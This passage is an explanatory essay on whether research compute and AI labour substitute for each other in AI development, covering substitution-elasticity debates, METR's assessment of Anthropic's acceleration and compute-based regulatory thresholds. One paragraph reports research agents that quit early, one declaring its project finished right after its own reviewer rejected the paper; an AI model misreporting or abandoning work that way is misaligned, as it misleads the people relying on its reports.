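| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | Unlimited |

The three columns hardly differ for the first tenfold increase in labour, and after a millionfold increase they differ enormously.

With equal weights the formula is symmetrical, so the same table applies to a company that keeps its researchers and buys chips. A hundred times the compute multiplies its research output by 3.9 at ρ = −0.4 and by 6.0 at ρ = −0.2. Even unlimited chips would multiply it by no more than 5.7 or 32, respectively. A government with as much compute as the company had before buying chips, but a hundredth of the researchers, would produce 4 percent of the company's original output at ρ = −0.4 and 6 percent at ρ = −0.2. Unlimited chips would raise that to 5.7 or 32 percent, and with no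 researchers the government's output would be zero.

That result is about discovering methods, and such a government could still train good models with published ones. Compute can now also supply labour, because AI agents that can write code and run experiments run on chips. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A buyer of chips with access to good agents therefore has more labour available than its staff alone can provide.

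Equal weights are only a convenient assumption. If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, each input's share of spending, as a fraction, equals the percentage rise in output from a 1 percent increase in that input. At the example's starting point, this is also the input's weight in the formula. By one estimate, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models, which would give compute a weight of two thirds. At ρ = −0.4, unlimited labour would then raise output 2.8-fold, while unlimited compute would raise it almost 16-fold.

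### The argument from manufacturing

People began publicly disputing the value of ρ in early 2025 because of forecasts of a software intelligence explosion on a fixed number of chips. In such an explosion, research labour could grow a thousandfold or more, so the lower rows of the table matter most.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argued that such an explosion was unlikely. Epoch AI thought it would be about as likely as not if research effort were the only input. But research also needs data from experiments, and nobody had a good estimate of how far effort could replace experiments. The article therefore used Oberfield and Raval's estimate for American manufacturing, an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital. It concluded that with an elasticity that low, an explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. An elasticity of 0.7 means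 ρ = −0.43, and with equal weights the ceiling is fivefold.

Epoch AI also found that, of the software fields it had studied, AI had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress in methods, each about three- to fourfold a year. That fits the idea that experiments matter, but it would also happen if increased funding were paying for more of everything in the field. Epoch AI also noted that programming tools had automated much research work without dramatically accelerating science. It acknowledged that all this evidence was of low quality and did not rule out an elasticity of 1 or more in AI research.

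Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (April 2025). He reported that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which with equal weights means a ceiling of about 2 to 100. He mainly objected to applying these estimates to AI research at all, because the underlying studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude.

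In the formula, doubling labour with the same compute raises output to 1.38 at ρ = −0.4, 1.40 at ρ = −0.2 and 1.41 at ρ = 0. Output has a ceiling of 5.7 in the first case, 32 in the second and none in the third. Factory data would have to be precise enough to distinguish 1.38, 1.40 and 1.41 to show which case applies.

Estimates over longer periods also tend to show weaker bottlenecks. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms cannot use a sudden influx of workers well with their existing equipment, but in time they invent ways of working that suit the new ratio of workers to equipment. Davidson thinks that AI systems that do research very fast could reorganise their work in days or weeks, whereas a human industry would take years. That might be true of planning and coding, but it is harder to see how reorganising could shorten a training run that takes a month.

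Another objection is that studies of factories measure L by the effect of more workers, while AI systems would also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers what would happen if every researcher at a company became as good as its best one. Their median guess was that progress would be six times faster. If they are right, progress would exceed the ceiling of 5.7 with no extra staff, so ρ would have to be closer to zero or the weight on labour higher. This is weak evidence, though, because only eight people answered and they were guessing about a situation nobody has seen.

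Davidson also relies on his own judgement that a maximum speed-up below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because unlimited researchers could optimise every part of the process, stop unpromising experiments early and choose much better ones. This leads him to a ρ between −0.2 and 0. The interviewed researchers' range of 2 to 20 is too wide to distinguish a ρ of −0.2 from one of −0.4, since a thousandfold increase in labour gives a speed-up within that range at either value.

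### Counting chips or counting experiments

A more basic disagreement is about what K should measure. Researchers need experiments rather than FLOP, and when methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Davidson thinks this undermines the sceptics' argument, because the input they hold fixed would grow during an intelligence explosion.

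A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that better methods don't let a company do more of them. If a company's research compute equals one full-sized run, it can do a hundred experiments at 1 percent of full size, no matter how efficient its methods are. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from small runs, and that progress did not slow as large runs became harder to repeat. But the number of researchers grew over the same period, which may have hidden a slowing effect.

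The history of the field counts against the formula if K means raw compute. If research compute has grown 10,000 times more than research labour since 2012, and the two had equal weight at the start, then at ρ = −0.4 doubling compute today would increase research output by only 1.5 percent. Companies would have little reason to keep spending so much of their research budgets on chips. So either the elasticity is higher than in manufacturing, or the scarce input is something that has grown far less than raw compute, such as the number of near-full-size experiments.

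Davidson also argues that a company needs only one way to improve AI that isn't limited by compute. For example, it might improve the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, without training a large model. His final estimate was a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. His view is therefore closer to Epoch AI's than the argument over ρ suggests, and he was unsure whether they disagreed about the conclusion.

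### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate the elasticity from AI companies themselves. Their idea was to look at how companies respond to prices. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers. If the two are good substitutes, a company should shift heavily towards chips, and if they are complements, it should barely change the mix. For a company that keeps its costs as low as possible, the formula implies

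ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, compute per employee should grow by a factor of 2^σ.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. Staff numbers came from the data firm PitchBook and include people who do no research. Wages came from financial statements for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, and job advertisements and salary websites filled the gaps. The price of compute was the cost of renting the GPUs each company probably used.

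Research compute was the hardest to measure. Whitfill and Wu estimated it for each company and year by adding up the training compute of the company's known models and dividing by three, because a news report put OpenAI's research spending in 2024 at a third of its training spending. They applied that ratio to every company and year.

With compute measured in FLOP, the estimated elasticity is 2.58, so compute and labour are strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models:

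E = x × K/T

T is the compute the company uses to train its models, and x accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller experiments. If they can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of full size, x is 1,000. With training compute added to the regression, the estimated elasticity of substitution drops to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

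The same spending can support both answers, as an invented example shows. Over some years, the price of a FLOP falls by 90% relative to wages, and a company's training compute and its research compute per employee both grow 100-fold.

| | Change in price relative to wages | Change in quantity per employee | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in FLOP | 10 times cheaper | 100 times more | 2 |
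| Near-full-size experiments | 10 times more expensive | No change | 0 |

An experiment at 1 percent of full size now takes 100 times as many FLOP, each at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. The company paid that higher cost to keep the same number of experiments per employee, which suggests it couldn't do without the experiments. Measured only in FLOP, its spending looks as if chips could replace people, because it bought far more compute once compute became cheap.

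The results change less with the choice of sample than with the definition of compute:

| Sample or method | Elasticity, compute in FLOP | Elasticity, near-full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted for influences on both wages and compute use | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

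Whitfill and Wu describe all of these as qualitatively similar to the main results. The 0.89 estimate doesn't fit that description, because an elasticity below 1 means that compute and labour are complements, although the data can't distinguish 0.89 from 1. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would let unlimited labour speed up research roughly 300-fold, so in practice it is still closer to Davidson's position than to Epoch AI's.

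The fixed ratio of one third is a greater problem, especially for the second estimate. If research compute is always a third of training compute, K/T never changes, so the number of full-size experiments is constant by assumption. The second regression therefore tests only whether, for a given amount of training compute, companies employed fewer people when compute became cheaper relative to wages. They did not, but a company that is growing quickly may hire for many reasons unrelated to experiments. The ratio also looks wrong for 2024 if only about a tenth of OpenAI's development compute went into final runs. A wrong ratio would matter little if it were constant, but there is no evidence that it was.

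Whitfill and Wu did not choose between the two versions in their paper. The first has better data, but adding training compute to the regression reversed the answer, which should not have happened if the first version were right. In September 2026 both helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls the findings inconclusive.

### What the elasticity changes in forecasts

Whitfill and Wu also show why forecasters care about an elasticity of 1. In their model, the quality of methods, A, improves at the rate

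dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

F is the research output from the constant-elasticity formula and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the next one, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work at once. If the elasticity is below 1 and research compute is fixed, F has a ceiling. Progress can then keep accelerating only if φ is above 1, meaning each improvement makes the next percentage gain easier. In that case a constant number of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, progress can keep accelerating as long as φ + λ exceeds 1, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

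The exponent λ matters even if labour replaces compute perfectly. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second identical factory doubles the supply of goods, but a second team that repeats the first team's research adds almost nothing. A million AI researchers would each need something different and worthwhile to work on.

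Some forecasts leave out the compute needed for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI systems that take over a growing share of research tasks, with an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49 percent of his simulations, which draw uncertain inputs from plausible ranges. An elasticity below 1 doesn't prevent this acceleration, because AI keeps shrinking the set of tasks that only people can do. But the model includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers. Tadepalli states that it doesn't cover bottlenecks in experimental compute, so the result applies only if the AI researchers can run enough experiments.

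*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* instead examines how much each step in AI capability adds to research output. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise research output by about 15 percent. A rough calculation from engineers' reports gives 9 percent at most, though the figure seems to be rising. If AI labour became plentiful while experiments remained scarce, the figure would fall again, at a speed that depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute.

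### Experiments with randomised budgets

The elasticity is hard to estimate from company records because managers give more chips to teams whose ideas look promising. If those teams then discover more, it is unclear whether the chips or the ideas were responsible. Whitfill and Wu therefore planned randomised trials. In the most direct design, a company would randomly assign its research teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, and a company racing its competitors has little reason to deprive a good team of chips.

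*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests two cheaper options. One is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. Their answers could reveal extreme cases, since doubling one input would increase progress by 50 percent if the inputs were perfect substitutes with equal weights, and not at all if they were perfect complements. But a manager would have to distinguish a 38 percent gain from a 41 percent gain to choose between the disputed values of ρ.

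The other option is to use AI systems to do the research. An experimenter can run a hundred copies of an AI researcher as easily as one, and with a hundred times the labour the formula gives clearly different answers: 3.9, 6.0 or 10 times the output. Suitable test environments already exist. In *RSIGym* (2026), an AI agent must divide a budget between generating data, training candidate models and evaluating them, and the experimenter can change the budget while keeping everything else the same. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments. Each has 40 hours on a single advanced GPU, and a separate AI agent writes and runs the code, so differences in programming skill matter less. Repeating the test with 4 or 400 GPU hours would show how far good choices make up for having less compute.

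Randomisation is necessary here too. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents that used more of their compute budget scored higher, with a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs even when the agent and the model were the same. But the agents chose how much compute to use, and some may have used more because their search was already going well. Agents that used less than a quarter of the budget still completed all 40 experiments they were allowed, by choosing methods that needed less compute.

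AI agents may also respond to a budget differently from people. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents spent less than half of their budget for running AI models. One declared its project finished seven hours early, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. Another tried six approaches, ruled them all out within 14 hours and never changed course in the remaining 110. If agents like these gained little from a larger budget, that might be because they lack persistence rather than because more compute is of little use.

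Even a successful small trial would show only that labour can replace compute in the search for methods that work at small scale. Methods that a team finds with 40 GPU hours may not help in a run of 10^26 FLOP.

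## What Anthropic's internal figures show, 2026

Only large companies run experiments close to full size, and until 2026 they kept nearly all their records private. Anthropic has since let outsiders see some of its records. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

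That total doesn't show how much goes to research. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed that AI companies publish how they divide their compute, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. It released a snapshot of its own figures and said it would expect them to change if companies agreed to slow down.

### METR's assessment

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, investigated much more closely and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

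METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI capability index that combines many test scores on one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1–2.9 |
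| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

METR offers two possible reasons for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The estimate also depends on unreleased Anthropic models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that newer internal models raised it to 1.9. Based on the released models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

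METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It did not find AI making highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. AI mostly helps by making human researchers faster.

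Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, part of its lead is knowledge that would fit in a report and that a rival could use without buying more chips. Partway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it splits compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

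Anthropic's estimates had been close to METR's. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and if the doubling is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models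 had already crossed this threshold in July. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold based on the progress it expects.

### How much faster the researchers must be

For overall progress to double, AI has to speed up the researchers by much more than a factor of 2. Ryan Greenblatt does the arithmetic in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's apparent claim of a fourfold gain in productivity from an early version of Mythos. He assumes that methods improve at a rate proportional to

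labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

This is the constant-elasticity formula with an elasticity of 1. "Labour" here means how fast everyone at the company would have to work without AI, in meetings as well as at the keyboard, to get as much done as they now do with it. If labour becomes four times as fast and research compute stays the same, methods improve 4^0.55 ≈ 2.14 times as fast.

Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to methods and one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Overall progress is therefore

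(2/3) × 2.14 + 1/3 ≈ 1.76 times as fast

To double the overall rate of progress, methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast, since (2/3) × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. If research compute is unchanged, labour has to speed up by a factor of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, gets a range of 4 to 9 from similar assumptions. She guesses about 10 for today, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, which is close to her guess but supports it only weakly, because people are poor judges of their own productivity. When Anthropic mentioned a fourfold gain, Greenblatt guessed 1.55, and he thought well-informed employees would also put it closer to 1.5 than to 4.

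The exponents are also guesses. Greenblatt considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order, and doesn't trust the formula if an input grows more than about thirtyfold. The last two columns in this table are for the next argument, about how to divide METR's 80 percent.

| Exponent on labour | Exponent on research compute | Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Credit to AI | Credit to research compute |
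|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 56% | 24% |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 5.3 | 44% | 36% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 21 | 24% | 56% |

### Tadepalli's case for research compute

The speed-ups in the third column assume that the company's research compute stays on its old path. Tadepalli argued on 28 November that the company would have a strong incentive to add more compute than that. Researchers who can write and test code faster have more experiments waiting for chips, so each extra chip becomes more valuable.

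In Greenblatt's formula, with L for labour and C for research compute, one more unit of compute adds

0.45 × (L/C)^0.55

to research output. Suppose AI makes labour K times as productive. With the same compute, the return on an extra chip rises by a factor of K^0.55. If chips still cost the same and progress is still worth as much to the company, it should keep adding compute until the return falls back to its old level. That happens when L/C is back where it started, so research compute also has to grow K-fold. Output then grows by

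K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a log scale, labour accounts for 55 percent of this gain and research compute for 45 percent. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80 percent, attributing 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to research compute. That leaves 20 percent for any other factors METR had in mind.

METR's finding doesn't conflict with this, because it is about training compute, not research compute. The interviews also partly support Tadepalli. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his article, one researcher told METR that ideas and compute were now the only bottlenecks, and another described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked.

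The weakest assumption is that extra compute always costs the same. A company that wants more chips for research this month has to take them from training or from paying customers, and it will give up the least valuable uses first. Suppose the cost of the next chip rises in proportion to C^ε. The company then stops adding compute sooner, when

C has grown by K^(0.55/(0.55 + ε))

and AI's share of the joint gain is

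(0.55 + ε)/(1 + ε)

The table applies these formulas to a company whose researchers have become four times as productive.

| Rise in marginal cost when research compute doubles | Growth in research compute | AI's share of the joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0-fold | 55% |
| 1.4-fold | 2.1-fold | 70% |
| 2-fold | 1.6-fold | 78% |
| 2.4-fold | 1.5-fold | 80% |
| 4-fold | 1.3-fold | 85% |

The marginal cost would have to rise about 2.4-fold with each doubling for AI to get 80 percent of the credit and research compute the other 20. Barlark gives Tadepalli's figure as about 2.5. If labour and compute are complements, the return on extra chips rises more steeply, and AI's share stays below 75 percent even when the cost quadruples with each doubling.

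A steep rise is easy to believe over a few months, since companies order chips long in advance, but harder to believe over a year in which Anthropic's spending grew about fourfold. Tadepalli calculates that AI would get 80 percent only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if a leading company paid so little attention to where its chips go.

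However, steady growth in compute can't explain an acceleration. Research compute was already growing before October 2025, so Tadepalli's explanation works only if it rose above its previous trend. If AI and research compute together doubled Anthropic's progress, each had to be about 2.5 times what its earlier trend would have given. If total compute stayed on trend, the share going to research would have had to grow 2.5-fold, which is impossible if research already took more than 40 percent. Testing this directly would require a record of Anthropic's compute allocation from before October 2025 until now, not just a snapshot.

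Part of the disagreement may also be about what to count as AI's contribution. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effects of the extra research compute, since without AI there would have been little reason to add it. That is reasonable when estimating what would have happened without AI assistance, but a regulator might instead ask what would happen if a rule kept research compute on its old path.

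If AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive and research compute also rises 2.5-fold, overall progress doubles. If research compute instead stays on its old path, overall progress is only 1.44 times as fast, so the rule would remove more than half of the acceleration. Extra research compute with no help from AI would make progress 1.34 times as fast. These numbers assume an elasticity of 1, and stronger complementarity would make the rule more effective.

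### Reinforcement learning and the two loss curves

Some of the acceleration may have come from a change in how companies train models, rather than from faster research. Epoch AI found that leading models began improving faster in 2024, around the same time as reasoning models emerged and developers focused more on reinforcement learning. If Anthropic got much of that benefit later than its rivals, some of its rapid progress after October 2025 was catching up. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation.

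Reinforcement learning can produce gains of the required size. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reproduces figures that Kaplan published on 4 December to show how much a model's pretraining loss leaves out. The three Claude models had about the same loss, but the summary doesn't give the loss values.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About equal | 130 |
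| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | About equal | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About equal | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scores 15.5 points above GPT-4o, though its loss is no lower. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3.

OpenAI's full loss curve shows the same pattern over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the curve hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came after pretraining, except for the larger GPT-4.5.

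But a late gain from reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation for Anthropic. The 10-point rise from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet was complete by February 2025, so METR's slower comparison period already includes a good part of it. Pretraining has also improved since then, which reinforcement learning can't explain. OpenAI's loss began falling again with GPT-5.3. Anthropic's loss curve starts with the first Claude in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

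Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of these curves are comparable. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. METR saw separate measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning at Anthropic, which could show how much each contributed, but only the combined index is public.

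### Smaller training runs and a large research budget

Kaplan wrote in the same article that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that people usually overestimate the compute behind Claude. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that McCandlish later clarified that these figures include reinforcement learning. The 2020 study that persuaded much of the industry to train larger models lists Kaplan and McCandlish as its first two authors.

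Yet Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with McCandlish's figure, which is for training compute, because Kaplan's remark also covers research compute.

If an hour on an H100, a common AI chip, costs $2 and yields 1.4 × 10^18 useful FLOP, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Serving users takes a large part of the rest, but the remainder could still pay for experiments that use many times the compute of a single model.

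In an invented example, a company trains its best model with 10^26 FLOP in each of two successive years. Between the two training runs, it uses 10^27 FLOP on experiments and finds methods that are three times as efficient. The second model's effective compute is three times the first's, and all of the gain counts as algorithmic progress because training compute didn't change. But finding those methods took ten times the compute of a final training run. Attempts to use published models to divide the credit between compute and algorithms leave out these experiments, because they count only the compute used to train each model.

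So a rival can't conclude from McCandlish's figure that it could match Anthropic with enough chips for one run of 10^26 FLOP. It would also need the methods, which it would have to find with its own research compute or get from someone else. Anthropic is trying to prevent the latter with its redactions.

"Most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who estimates the size of AI models from prices and hardware, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5, the newest and largest Claude models, having used more than 10^26. Nesov also thinks one of the smaller models may have learned partly from Mythos's outputs. If so, the smaller model's total depends on whether Anthropic counts any of Mythos's compute, the same difficulty as with DistilBERT and its teacher.

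### What a compute threshold misses

Under several laws, training compute determines which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26. According to McCandlish, some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used "far less" than 10^26 FLOP, so they fall below California's threshold. The EU's threshold would cover more of them, but some might fall below that too.

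As methods improve, models of a given capability can also fall below a fixed compute threshold. If methods became three times as efficient every year at all scales, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train now would take 10^25 in about two years. At the sixfold rate of the Rosetta Stone estimate, that drop would take about 15 months. Methods that work better at larger scale would slow the decline for developers who stay well below the threshold.

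International agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters have the same weakness. backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposal that companies publish their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to use them. If capable models need less compute than the planners assumed, more clusters are large enough and a secret project is easier to hide. Nesov thinks the danger depends on the level at which threatening capabilities begin. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the methods found in 2026 are about three times as efficient, in which case matching Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 FLOP.

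Tadepalli concludes that limits on research compute deserve more attention. Such limits would affect the discovery of methods, which a cap on the size of a single run barely affects. But they would be harder to enforce, because a company can split its research into thousands of small jobs, and from outside a data centre these look much like serving customers.

OpenAI's Pachocki published the company's loss curve to argue that developers should adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements rather than FLOP, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A loss limit would account for better methods as well as larger runs. Kaplan welcomed the data but objected that developers can shift the measured loss by changing the training mix or the test format. He also argued that a cap on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which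 may be more dangerous. With a limit of 0.89, for instance, OpenAI would have had to hold back GPT-4.5 but could have released the more capable o3.

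## Where the important methods came from and how much compute they needed

Until about 2024, researchers published many of the methods behind leading models in enough detail for readers to work out who had found them and on what machines. Those papers show how much compute the discoveries took and how many of them were made outside the big companies.

### Six methods and their first papers

| Method | First paper | Where | First large-scale use |
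|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | MIT and University of Toronto | 2017, Google |
| Attention | 2014 | Université de Montréal | 2016, Google Translate |
| Transformer | 2017 | Google | 2020, GPT-3 |
| Preference-based training | 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | 2022, InstructGPT |
| Rotary encoding | 2021 | Zhuiyi Technology, Shenzhen | 2022, PaLM |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Stanford and University at Buffalo | 2023, Llama |

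In early 2014, a typical translation network turned a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers and produced the translation from that list, which worked badly for long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, a student visiting Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montréal, developed an alternative, called attention, with Bengio and Kyunghyun Cho. For each new word of the translation, their network gives every word of the original a weight and draws mostly on the words with the highest weights. Each of their main models took about five days to train on a single GPU. They thanked Canada's national science and engineering research council, public computing centres and CIFAR, which had supported Bengio and other neural network researchers since 2004.

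Three years later, eight people working at Google, one of them a student intern, kept attention and dropped the word-by-word reading around it, so a GPU could process all the words of a passage at once. They trained all the models in their Transformer paper on one machine with eight GPUs. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that this training took a total of 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A single H100 doing 1.4 × 10^18 useful FLOP an hour, at $2 an hour, could repeat it in 29 hours for about $57.

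The mixture of experts took much longer to reach large models. In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton trained several small networks along with another that selected which of them should handle each case, and tested the system on spoken vowels. In 2017, 26 years later, a Google team used the idea in language models with up to 137 billion parameters. The experiments for the version that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published in 2024 used 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 3,000 times as much as those for the Transformer paper.

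Preference-based training came from researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, who built on earlier university work. People compare two short clips of a system's behaviour, a network learns to predict which clip they will prefer, and reinforcement learning uses its predictions as the reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. People preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Even for the largest InstructGPT, this added training took less than 2 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3. In 2023 a Stanford group published a simpler version of preference training, which Meta used for Llama 3.

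Jianlin Su and his colleagues developed rotary encoding, a way to represent word order in a Transformer, at a company that sells customer-service chatbots. The method rotates pairs of numbers in each token's representation by an angle proportional to the token's position, so that a comparison of two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Their experiments took about 10^20 FLOP. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, tested the method and publicised it in English within months, and Google used it in PaLM about a year after it first appeared.

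FlashAttention gives the same result as ordinary attention, but it compares tokens in small blocks to avoid writing a huge table to a GPU's slower memory. Tri Dao, Dan Fu and their colleagues developed it with support from American public research agencies and corporate sponsors. They used 6 × 10^20 FLOP on hardware equivalent to about eight A100s, the leading AI chip of the time. Meta was using part of their code within a year.

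Three of the six methods started in universities, but only the 1991 study of how networks can divide up a task seems clearly to be basic research under the OECD's definition. Bahdanau wanted better translations and Dao wanted faster training, so both were doing applied research. The Google team was also doing applied research, but it relied on an idea from a publicly funded laboratory.

### Barnett's catalogue of 36 methods

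Six famous successes are a poor sample. Barnett made a more systematic list of 36 pretraining methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models from 2024 whose developers described their training in detail. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours strict limits on AI development.

For each method, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison. Barnett also recorded how many operations per second the researchers' hardware could perform, because some methods need many chips but little calculation. For example, a new way of splitting a model across GPUs leaves the results of training unchanged, so a few training steps are enough to test it. One such method from 2021 took negligible FLOP, but its developers needed the equivalent of about 1,500 A100s. Nine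 of the 36 methods took negligible FLOP.

Among the rest, compute per method grew 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the experiments behind a typical method roughly doubled every year.

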